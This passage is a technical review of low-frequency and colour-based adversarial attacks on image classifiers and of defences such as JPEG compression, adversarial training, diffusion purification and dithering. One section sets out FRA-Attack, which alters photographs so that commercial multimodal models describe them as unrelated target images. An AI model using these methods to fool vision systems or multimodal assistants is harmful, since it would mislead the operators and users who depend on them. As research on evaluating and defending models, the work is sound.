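| Transfer between ordinary networks | No gain |
| Transfer to adversarially trained and defended networks, untargeted | Much better |
| Transfer to the same networks, targeted | Neither attack works |

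In the white-box tests, the low-frequency attack did about equally well on the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, while the unrestricted attack was much weaker on the adversarially trained one. Transfer followed a similar pattern. When the source was adversarially trained, low-frequency perturbations fooled the defended networks almost as often as they fooled NASNet. Restricting perturbations to low frequencies therefore preserves their strength on defended models, where unrestricted perturbations lose much of theirs, but it does not seem to make them transfer better in general.

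Sharma and colleagues got the same trends when they replaced the mask with a Gaussian blur or shrank the perturbation and enlarged it again. All these comparisons were between perturbations with equal $\epsilon$, but the low-frequency ones were easier to see.

### No benefit on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues also applied the low mask on CIFAR-10, attacking the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with ten steps of PGD at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies never helped this attack.

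| Patterns kept along each axis | White-box success | Transfer from an adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24 | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% |

Perturbations built on an ordinary network had a success rate of 14.4% at every setting except the tightest, where the rate was 14.0%. These rates provide almost no information about frequency, because the target misclassifies 12.9% of test images without any attack. If those errors count as successes, the perturbations fooled it on few other images.

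Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to image size. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so they hold at most 15.5 cycles along each axis, the same limit as the tightest ImageNet mask. Measured in cycles per image, even an unrestricted CIFAR-10 perturbation is therefore low-frequency by the standards of the ImageNet test.

The white-box column still shows how much this network depends on lower frequencies. Keeping 16 along each axis removes three quarters of the patterns but weakens the attack by only eight percentage points. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that perturbations of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network shift towards low frequencies.

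### Shared sensitivity or too few parameters to overfit

A low-frequency perturbation might transfer to other models for two main reasons. The models may be sensitive to the same low-frequency patterns, or the perturbation may have too few parameters to fit the quirks of the model it was built on. The second reason would apply to perturbations of any frequency.

The results with equal-sized masks favour shared sensitivity as the explanation. If a small number of parameters were enough, the random mask should have transferred about as well as the low mask, but it did worse. However, a shared sensitivity to low frequencies should also have made attacks transfer better between ordinary networks, and it did not. Sharma and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks share weaknesses across the spectrum, so restricting an attack to low frequencies gives no advantage. Adversarial training removes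 many of the weaknesses outside the low frequencies, so the main weaknesses that defended models still share with the source model are low-frequency ones.

These results do not show why the low-frequency weaknesses remain. Low frequencies may be intrinsically hard to defend, or the perturbations used in training may rarely have been low-frequency.

#### Small kernels that transfer at high frequencies

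The kernels that Warnecke and Rieck learned point towards the other explanation. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine weights per colour channel. Its perturbation is mostly fine detail, yet it often fools networks it was not trained on. Warnecke and Rieck argue that such small kernels can hardly encode the properties of a particular model.

The transfer score is the success rate of a kernel trained on another model, as a percentage of the success rate of the kernel trained on the target itself. A score of 100% means that the two kernels work equally well on the target.

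| Kernel trained on | PSNR | Used on VGG-13 | Used on ResNet-50 | Used on Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 20 dB | 100% | 102% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 dB | 93% | 100% | 82% |
| Inception v3 | 20 dB | 86% | 69% | 100% |
| VGG-13 | 30 dB | 100% | 98% | 102% |
| ResNet-50 | 30 dB | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Inception v3 | 30 dB | 91% | 75% | 100% |

The VGG-13 kernel seems to beat ResNet-50's own kernel at 20 dB, but its distortion has about 10% more energy (a PSNR of 19.9 dB, compared with 20.3 dB).

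Even a high score can mean a low absolute fooling rate. The best 3 × 3 kernel for Inception v3 fooled it on about 32% of images at 20 dB, so a kernel built on another model with a score of 96% would fool it on roughly 30%.

The ResNet-50 kernel is the main problem for the few-parameters explanation. It has 27 weights at both 20 dB and 30 dB, but at 30 dB it loses half its effect on the other two networks, so a kernel this small can evidently specialise in one network. The better transfer at 20 dB may come partly from the size of the distortion, since a typical change of 25 brightness steps is likely to harm any classifier. Random noise already beat the Sobel filter on VGG-13 at equal PSNR, but the transfer test did not include noise for comparison.

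Warnecke and Rieck also fitted each kernel to many photographs at once, whereas Sharma and colleagues built a new masked perturbation for each image. Having to work on many images might itself make an attack less specific to one model. Nobody appears to have published a fair test, which would train low-pass and high-pass kernels of equal size and compare how well they transfer at the same PSNR.

### Transfer of colour shifts

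Colour attacks have few parameters and often transfer much better than pixel-wise attacks. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this with ColorFool, which randomly shifts the colours of image regions until the source model fails. They compared it with four pixel-wise attacks and with SemanticAdv, which applies one shift of hue and saturation to the whole image. The table gives transfer rates on ImageNet between ResNet-50, the smaller ResNet-18 and the older AlexNet.

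| Attack | ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 to AlexNet | AlexNet to ResNet-50 | AlexNet to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 12.3% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Iterated FGSM with a blurred gradient | 23.5% | 17.6% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| DeepFool | 7.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| SparseFool | 16.7% | 17.6% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| SemanticAdv | 54.0% | 76.9% | 35.9% | 43.1% |
| ColorFool | 34.8% | 59.2% | 11.4% | 14.7% |

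ColorFool transfers better than all four pixel-wise attacks when ResNet-50 is the source, but it has no advantage over the blurred-gradient attack when AlexNet is the source. On CIFAR-10, it does clearly worse from AlexNet, transferring to the two ResNets on 5.9% and 5.5% of images, compared with 31.5% and 34.9% for the blurred-gradient attack.

Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute ColorFool's transfer to its randomness, which keeps it from overfitting the source model as a gradient attack does. Randomness alone cannot explain why the direction of transfer matters so much, because the search is equally random on AlexNet. A likelier reason is that ColorFool strengthens its colour shifts only until the source model misclassifies the image. AlexNet is the weaker classifier, with 51.7% accuracy on clean images against 72.6% for ResNet-50. If it misclassifies the image early, the attack stops at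 a faint shift, and a stronger network can still classify the image correctly.

The comparison did not control for how visible the distortions were. ColorFool may change many colours by any amount, while the two FGSM attacks keep every pixel within a small bound. Iterated FGSM also stops once the source model fails, so its images may lie just across that model's decision boundary, which would make them unlikely to fool another model. DeepFool seeks the smallest perturbation that fools the source model, so it is an even weaker baseline for transfer.

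SemanticAdv transferred best in all four columns, which Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute to its large, unnatural-looking colour changes across the whole image. ColorFool without its rules for natural colours transferred about as well as the full version, at 36.2% from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 and 60.8% to AlexNet. These results suggest that the size and extent of a colour change strongly affect transfer, but they do not isolate the effect of low frequencies.

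### A benchmark from 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and reran many of them under the same conditions. Most of the tests used ResNet-50 as the source model, 1,000 ImageNet-type images, $\epsilon = 16/255$ and ten steps for untargeted attacks. The targets included convolutional networks, vision transformers and defended models.

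The benchmark includes Dong and colleagues' translation-invariant method (TIM), which blurs the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, but not DCT masks or colour filters. Wang and colleagues applied TIM on top of the momentum attack MI-FGSM, so comparing this combination with MI-FGSM alone shows what the blur adds.

| Target | MI-FGSM | With a blurred gradient (TIM) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 57.9% |
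| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4% | 46.9% |
| Inception v3 | 37.4% | 38.9% |
| ViT | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| PiT | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| Visformer | 26.2% | 23.2% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| HGD (trained denoiser) | 17.9% | 25.4% |
| Randomised smoothing | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| NRP (purifies the image) | 58.5% | 56.6% |
| DiffPure (purifies with a diffusion model) | 13.3% | 32.3% |

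Blurring lowers the average success rate on the seven ordinary targets from 34.3% to 31.1%, but raises it on the five defended targets from 31.5% to 37.7%. The pattern that Sharma and colleagues found in 2019 therefore largely holds on newer architectures and defences, even though the sign step puts some high frequencies back into the TIM perturbation.

The blur adds only 1.1 percentage points in the adversarial training column, whereas Sharma and colleagues saw a large gain on their adversarially trained network. But scores in this column vary little between attacks, and even plain iterated FGSM, which transfers poorly elsewhere, scores 39.7%. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, so most of these errors probably occur without an attack, and the column is a poor test of either method.

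Among ordinary models, the blur's largest losses relative to MI-FGSM's success rate are on the transformers Swin (about 32%) and PiT (about 27%). Dong and colleagues justified the blur by the way convolutional networks respond to shifted images, and it may do worse on these models because a transformer that divides the image into fixed patches may respond differently. Insensitivity to low frequencies is an unlikely cause, since Kim, Kim and Lee's phase attack concentrated its distortion there when it attacked transformers.

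The benchmark also helps explain a conflict with the ColorFool experiments, in which blurring the gradient nearly doubled transfer from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, both ordinary networks. The blurred attack also fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.2% of images, compared with 87.3% for the unblurred attack. A blur alone should not make a white-box attack so much stronger, so the two attacks probably ran with different settings. Wang and colleagues warn that such unfair comparisons are common in research on transfer, and found that several newer attacks do not outperform older baselines.

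Smoothing is also no longer among the strongest ways to improve transfer. TIM averages 38.8% over all 13 models, including the source, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Three attacks that don't rely on keeping the perturbation at low frequencies do much better. The spectrum simulation method, which averages 68.7%, also uses the DCT, but to rescale the image's frequencies at random before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the picture. Another attack mixes high-frequency content from other images into the input and averages 67.8%. OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, has the best result in the same category, at 91.2%.

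Targeted transfer has also improved. Sharma and colleagues could not make defended models output a chosen label, with or without the low mask. In the benchmark, OPS succeeded on 45.2% of images against the adversarially trained model and 70.0% against HGD, using up to 300 steps.

### Fourier and Gabor attacks

Kouni and colleagues directly compared AutoAttack, a standard set of strong pixel-wise attacks, with the Fourier-based PGD of Zhang and colleagues, which they found produces smoother distortions. They also introduced an attack based on Gabor patterns, which are short waves that fade out away from a centre. A large overlapping set of these patterns covers many positions, frequencies and directions. The table gives average transfer rates between different models.

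| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary models | ImageNet, defended models | CIFAR-100, ordinary models | CIFAR-100, defended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
| Fourier-based PGD | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Gabor-based attack | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |

Working in the Fourier domain gives no clear advantage. It helps by one or two percentage points on defended models and hurts on ordinary ones, especially on CIFAR-100. These differences are in the same direction as the results for masks and blurred gradients, but on ImageNet they are too small to be strong evidence.

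The Gabor-based attack transfers far better, and Kouni and colleagues credit sensitivities that architectures share beyond the simple division into low and high frequencies. However, their attack also has a different kind of limit. AutoAttack and the Fourier attack must keep every pixel within $\epsilon$, so their permitted perturbations form a cube. The Gabor attack's permitted perturbations form an ellipsoid:

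$$\delta^{T} M \delta \le \epsilon_G^2,$$

where the matrix $M$ depends on the Gabor patterns. The researchers chose $\epsilon_G$ so that the ellipsoid and the cube have equal volume. Equal volume does not mean equal visibility, because an ellipsoid can have the same volume as a cube and still reach much further in some directions. The Gabor attack did have better structural similarity scores on the example images. Even so, part of its advantage may come from the shape of the limit, and the experiment has no pixel-wise attack with a comparable ellipsoid or spherical limit to rule this out.

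### Smoothed gradients against multimodal models

Low-pass filtering also appears in attacks on commercial models that describe images in words. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, developed FRA-Attack and tested it on 15 multimodal models from seven vendors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

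The task is targeted captioning rather than classification. The attacker alters a source photograph so that a model describes it as if it were an unrelated target photograph. The tested model captions both the altered source and the target, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, with a score above 0.5 counting as a success. Yuan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of images and built the perturbations on three versions of CLIP, with 300 steps at $\epsilon = 16/255$.

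At each step, FRA-Attack weakens the high frequencies of the gradient $G$:

$$\tilde{G} = \mathrm{IDCT}\big((1-d)^p \odot \mathrm{DCT}(G)\big), \qquad d = \frac{\sqrt{u^2+v^2}}{\sqrt{H^2+W^2}}.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ give a pattern's position in the DCT table, and $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width. With the usual setting of $p = 1.5$, a horizontal pattern of 56 cycles across a 224-pixel image keeps 52% of its strength, and the fastest horizontal pattern keeps 16%. The finished perturbation is not strictly low-frequency, because there is no sharp cut-off and the attack adds momentum and takes the sign afterwards.

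FRA-Attack's loss also has a high-frequency component, which is computed on CLIP's features. CLIP divides the image into patches and computes a list of features for each one. FRA-Attack applies a DCT along the sequence of patches and matches the faster-varying components to those of the target photograph. One of the CLIP models has 14 patches in each row, so its features can complete at most seven cycles across the picture, far fewer than the pixels can. A patch's features can still depend on fine detail inside it, so the loss does not determine which pixel frequencies change.

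Yuan and colleagues removed each component in turn to measure its effect on three commercial models, all of which now have successors.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 (the best earlier attack) | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| FRA-Attack without the gradient filter | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% |
| FRA-Attack without the high-frequency feature loss | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% |
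| Full FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |

The gradient filter adds 5.5 percentage points on GPT-5.4 and 4.1 on Claude Opus 4.6, but subtracts 2.3 on Gemini 3 Flash. Results varied by two or three points between random seeds, so the drop on Gemini may be due to chance. Even so, these figures do not support the paper's claim that both components give a consistent gain.

A smaller test with 100 image pairs and six models measured the effect of making the filter stronger. The values in the middle column are derived from the formula.

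| Exponent p | Gradient kept at 56 cycles per image | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 62.8% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60.5% |
| 1.0 | 65% | 65.0% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 69.0% |
| 2.0 | 42% | 63.0% |
| 2.5 | 34% | 57.0% |
| 3.0 | 27% | 53.5% |

Moderate filtering helps, but at $p = 3$ the attack does nine points worse than with no filter, which suggests that lower frequencies do not always transfer better. The exact peak in success is uncertain because the sample is small.

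Yuan and colleagues argue that the filter removes gradient noise specific to the source models. If this version of the overfitting explanation is right, the filter should be especially useful when the attacker has only one source, because there are no other models to average out its noise. However, they acknowledge that the filter alone does not bring the same improvement with a single CLIP model, and they describe it as a technique for use with several sources. Their evidence therefore supports mild smoothing as one part of an attack that uses several source models more than it supports the idea that smoothing by itself prevents overfitting.

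## How defences fare against low-frequency distortions

Many defences assume that an adversarial perturbation is fine noise. The simplest ones clean the image before classification, using JPEG compression, a blur, a median filter or a lower bit depth, and need no retraining. They mostly remove fine detail and leave gradual variations across the image in place.

### What input cleaning removes

JPEG compression divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, applies the DCT, and rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size. The steps are small for low-frequency patterns and large for high-frequency ones, because people rarely notice when fine detail is lost. At quality 75, the usual brightness table has a step of 8 for a block's average and 50 for its finest diagonal pattern.

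Suppose an attacker changes every pixel of a flat grey block by two brightness levels. If all the pixels become brighter, the weight for the average rises by 16, which is exactly two rounding steps, so the change survives in full. If the pixels instead go up and down in a checkerboard, the largest weight is about 13, every weight rounds to zero, and the perturbation disappears. Both perturbations have the same L-infinity size and the same energy.

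A blur likewise weakens high-frequency patterns most. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window, so it does not scale each frequency by a fixed amount. It erases isolated specks and leaves a steady ramp unchanged. A 3 × 3 median also leaves a one-pixel checkerboard, the finest possible pattern, unchanged because five of the nine pixels in every window match the centre.

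Reduced bit depth fits the description least well. With three bits, each colour channel has eight levels about 36 steps apart, and a pixel changes level only if the perturbation pushes it past the midpoint between two levels. In a textured image, a change of eight steps moves about 22% of pixels to a different level, whether the pattern varies slowly or quickly across the image. Averaging over a region recovers most of a smooth pattern from these jumps, but not a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel.

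### JPEG and 3-bit images under the boundary attack

Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 and reduction to a bit depth of three on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used only photographs that the network still classified correctly after cleaning, so that the defence's mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either defence. After 30,000 queries, the low-frequency version reduced the average squared error to about 0.001, the threshold for success in the undefended test.

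The attack still needed far more queries against the defences than without them, where the median run took 1,128. Since the average was about 0.001, many individual runs probably ended above the threshold, and both attacks fail in one of the published examples.

The attacker did not need to know which transformation the defender used, but the attack queried the defended network, so every output reflected that transformation. Sharma and colleagues' results against the competition defences are stronger in this respect, because those perturbations were made using substitute models.

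### Colour shifts under input filters

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested seven attacks against reduced bit depth (one to seven bits), median filters and JPEG compression, and reported the result for whichever filter worked best. The three colour attacks still succeeded on more than 60% of images for every dataset and classifier, but filtering restored the correct class for around 70% of the images made by the pixel-wise attacks DeepFool and SparseFool.

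The filters were also used to detect attacks. The detector compares the classifier's probabilities before and after filtering and flags an image if the difference exceeds a threshold, which is set so that 5% of clean images are flagged. The table shows how many adversarial images went undetected by every filter when the target was ResNet-50 on private scenes.

| Attack | Escaped detection |
|---|---|
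| DeepFool | 1% |
| Iterated FGSM | 5% |
| SparseFool | 11% |
| Iterated FGSM with a blurred gradient | 19% |
| ColorFool without its colour rules | 72% |
| SemanticAdv | 73% |
| ColorFool | 75% |

Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the gap to spatial frequency, but the colour attacks also make much larger changes. Shamsabadi and colleagues also observe that more accurate classifiers require larger perturbations, which survive filtering better. The two versions of iterated FGSM give a fairer comparison, and the smoother one evades the defences more often. But the increase, from 5% to 19%, is small compared with the colour attacks' lead, and the two versions may have run with different settings.

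### Adversarial training

Adversarial training fits the network's weights $w$ to the worst perturbation that an attack finds within a permitted set $S$:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

In practice the network is trained only on the perturbations the attack finds, which are a tiny part of $S$. An L-infinity bound of 8/255 allows the whole image to be brightened uniformly by eight steps, but PGD follows the sign of the gradient at each pixel and rarely produces such a change. If a perturbation spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, as Yin and colleagues found for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, only 1/64 of the energy lies in the lowest eighth of frequencies along each axis. This share can grow during adversarial training, which shifts perturbations towards low frequencies. Large colour changes are outside $S$, so the attack cannot find them.

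Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this kind of training on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110. They combined it with prototype conformity loss (PCL), which restricts the network's internal features, and used iterated FGSM to make the training perturbations. These are the attacks' success rates:

| Attack | Ordinary training | PCL | PCL and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 96.9% | 56.0% | 50.0% |
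| Iterated FGSM with a blurred gradient | 96.3% | 61.9% | 57.7% |
| DeepFool | 85.5% | 78.4% | 66.5% |
| SemanticAdv | 86.7% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| ColorFool | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% |

The defended network resisted all the pixel-wise attacks better, but became easier to fool with a single shift of hue and saturation. Most of the protection against iterated FGSM came from PCL; adversarial training added only six percentage points.

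A defender could train on smooth distortions by restricting the inner attack to low DCT frequencies or to the settings of a colour curve. This should make the network more resistant to those distortions, but not necessarily to others. Amerehi and Healy cite evidence that networks trained under an L-infinity bound can remain vulnerable to attacks with other limits, and vice versa. Some of the work they cite trains networks on several kinds of perturbation at once, or on whichever does the most damage. PhaseAT, the closest example among the methods described earlier, trains on phase changes, but its reported gains are in accuracy on images from unfamiliar hospitals. A full test of low-frequency training would measure accuracy on clean images, under the trained distortion, and under ordinary PGD, since improving one could worsen the others.

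### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model can clean an image by first adding noise and then removing it step by step. The noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ increases. The added noise drowns the perturbation, and the model then reconstructs a plausible photograph.

Random noise has equal strength at all frequencies, so it hides a perturbation concentrated in a few frequencies less well than a spread-out one. Amerehi and Healy use $t = 0.15$, which under the usual noise schedule adds noise of about 66 brightness steps to each pixel and to each DCT weight. A perturbation that typically changes pixels by eight steps adds about 8 to each weight if it uses all frequencies evenly, about 64 if it uses only the lowest eighth along each axis, and about 256 if it uses only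 the lowest thirty-second, which is well above the noise. The model may then keep the slow variation as part of the scene.

Amerehi and Healy's magnitude and phase attacks could change any frequency, so they don't directly test how defences fare against low-frequency distortions. The table compares purification with training under an L-infinity bound of 4/255. Under either spectral attack, ordinary ResNet-50 was about 13% accurate and ordinary ViT-B about 2%.

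| Attack | ResNet-50, adversarial training | ResNet-50, purification | ViT-B, adversarial training | ViT-B, purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 70.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Pixel | 29.5% | 64.3% | 63.3% | 74.5% |
| Magnitude | 48.1% | 67.1% | 65.4% | 74.7% |
| Phase | 49.6% | 67.0% | 66.0% | 75.0% |

Adversarial training on pixel-wise attacks also helps against small spectral changes. It may therefore fail against ColorFool as much because the colour shifts are large as because they are low-frequency. Purification does even better, but on ViT-B most of its lead over adversarial training is already present on clean images.

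The test was also easier for the purifier because the attacker apparently did not account for it. The loss that Amerehi and Healy give for the attacks includes the classifier but not the purifier. Purification removed nearly all the damage on ViT-B, where the distortions were mainly at middle and low frequencies. This is encouraging, but the penalty on pixel changes kept the distortions small. In the 2026 transfer benchmark, by contrast, blurring the gradient more than doubled the attack's success rate against a diffusion purifier.

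A newer purifier is more exposed by design. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, found that pixel-wise attacks damage an image's magnitudes and phases more as frequency rises. Their method, FreqPure, therefore copies the low-frequency magnitudes of the attacked image into the reconstruction at every step:

$$\hat{A} = H \odot A_{\text{attacked}} + (1 - H) \odot A_{\text{reconstructed}},$$

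where $H$ is 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. FreqPure also keeps the low-frequency phases within a set range of those in the attacked image.

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 with FreqPure kept 59.8% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network in the same test. The attacker knew the defence and used an approximate gradient through it, though Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such gradients are hard to compute accurately. Their main tests cover only pixel-wise attacks. If an attacker changed only low-frequency magnitudes, FreqPure would copy those changes straight into the cleaned image.

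### Spectral correction for CLIP

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, defend CLIP with a method called CSR, which works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the image with a low-pass filter.
2. Compare CLIP's features for the image and the copy. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, leave the image alone.
3. Otherwise, add a small corrective perturbation $\delta$ to the image, chosen in three gradient steps to maximise

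$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\text{low}})\big) - \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big).$$

Here $f$ gives CLIP's features and $x_{\text{low}}$ is the filtered copy. The correction moves the features towards those of the copy and away from those of the suspect image. Over 16 datasets, average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 was 58.1% with CSR and 34.5% with a plain low-pass filter.

Nie and colleagues also tested AdvCF, the colour-curve attack of Zhao and colleagues, and an attack that replaces a corner of the image with an adversarial patch. Neither attack fits the assumption of fine noise spread over the image.

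| Defence | No attack | Patch | Colour curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| TTC (an earlier defence) | 40.9% | 30.0% | 6.4% |
| CSR | 62.5% | 57.3% | 3.7% |

CSR gives almost no protection against the colour curves. Nie and colleagues explain that the false colours survive the low-pass filter, so the copy is misleading too. Some images may also pass the similarity check in step 2, since the image and its copy share these colours.

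Undefended CLIP was much less vulnerable to an added low-frequency pattern than to a high-frequency one. The low-frequency pattern needed a bound of 16/255 to do as much damage as the high-frequency pattern did at 2/255, and it left visible waves. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that ResNet-50 was most sensitive to low-frequency random noise. Nie and colleagues do not report how CSR performs against the low-frequency pattern.

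They also report that roughly 90% of the gradient's energy in CLIP lies at middle and high frequencies, but most frequencies fall in those bands. Their filter's radius encloses 10% of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image and 4.5% of those in a 336-pixel image. If they used the same boundary here, the low-frequency shares they measured (about 10% to 11% and 5.2%) would be close to what an even spread of energy would produce.

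The attacker in these tests did not account for CSR. On some datasets, the defended model was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, for example 66.3% compared with 63.0% on the scene collection SUN397. The attack pushes the features away from the correct label, so reversing that push can reveal the label. An attacker who optimised through the defence could avoid revealing it this way.

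### Dithering followed by a blur

Dithering reduces the number of colours in a picture without changing its overall tones. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) dither images with the Floyd–Steinberg method, which rounds each pixel to one of $K$ levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. They then blur the result.

A simplified version of error-diffusion dithering passes each pixel's whole rounding error to the next pixel. If the only output levels are 0 and 100, a row of five pixels at 40 becomes (0, 100, 0, 100, 0), which still averages 40. If an attacker brightens the whole row to 60, the result is (100, 0, 100, 0, 100), which averages 60. Dithering scrambles the fine detail but preserves the shift in brightness. The blur also preserves this shift. On a 224-pixel image, the blur that Belousov and colleagues use keeps about 97% of a pattern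 with four cycles across the image, 69% at 13.5 cycles and 3% at 56.

The defence was tested on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, against pixel-wise attacks at 3/255. The strongest attack, SIA, averages gradients over many randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives cleaning. The table shows classification accuracy on the Pascal VOC photographs.

| Cleaning method | No attack | PGD | SIA |
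|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| JPEG | 94.6% | 52.7% | 2.8% |
| Blur alone | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| Dithering (K = 3) | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| Dithering (K = 3) and blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% |
| Diffusion with strong noise | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

Combining blur with dithering matches strong diffusion under SIA and loses much less accuracy on clean images. However, most of the benefit comes from the blur, since adding dithering gains less than one point under PGD and about ten under SIA.

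Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the dithering. Rounding has no useful gradient, so this attacker rounded the image during the attack but computed the gradient as if no rounding had occurred. Accuracy under SIA fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because rounding during the attack could badly damage the attack. When the attacker rounded at every step, even undefended DINOv2 kept an accuracy of up to 91.6%.

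An attacker could easily simulate the blur too, but the paper does not mention this. The gradient through a symmetric blur is the ordinary gradient with the same blur applied, so such an attacker would automatically favour low frequencies. The tests include neither this attack nor a colour filter.

### Models that rely on low frequencies

Defenders can also train a network to depend less on fine detail. According to Nie and colleagues, *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (Bu, Huang and Cui, 2023) made networks more robust by biasing them towards low-frequency information.

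Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, asked whether relying on low frequencies makes a network robust. They began with networks trained in part to make their internal features resemble human brain activity, which is known to improve robustness. They measured which frequencies each network relied on by looking at how the energy of PGD perturbations was distributed across frequencies. Networks with a larger share of this energy below 3.5 cycles per image tended to be more robust (a rank correlation of 0.87). The correlation was stronger (0.98) for the band from 28 to 56 cycles, which people use to recognize objects.

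They then trained new networks to rely on a chosen band by scrambling the phases of all frequencies outside it in 30% or 50% of the training images. Networks biased towards low frequencies were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so, even though their reliance had shifted much further than that of the brain-aligned networks. Biasing networks towards 28 to 56 cycles, or towards both bands together, made them less robust. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequency is mostly a by-product of learning more human-like features.

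The term "low frequency" also covers bands with different effects. Among the brain-aligned and control networks, those that relied more on frequencies of 7 to 14 cycles per image tended to be less robust. Most of that range lies within the band that Guo and colleagues attack at $r = 1/8$.

Greater reliance on low frequencies could make a network more vulnerable to smooth distortions. Shao and colleagues measure this reliance by the share of a PGD perturbation's energy that falls in low frequencies. That share cannot show whether a low-frequency attack of a given size does more damage than before. Their robustness tests cannot show this either, because they use ordinary PGD, which can change any frequency.

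Evidence from natural image damage suggests a trade-off. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and training with random noise both improved accuracy on high-frequency damage but reduced it on low-frequency damage such as fog and loss of contrast. This evidence is indirect, because neither method specifically targets reliance on low frequencies and fog is not an optimised attack. A direct test would compare how much a DCT-restricted attack and a colour-curve attack reduce accuracy in the networks that Shao and colleagues trained and in their ordinary networks.
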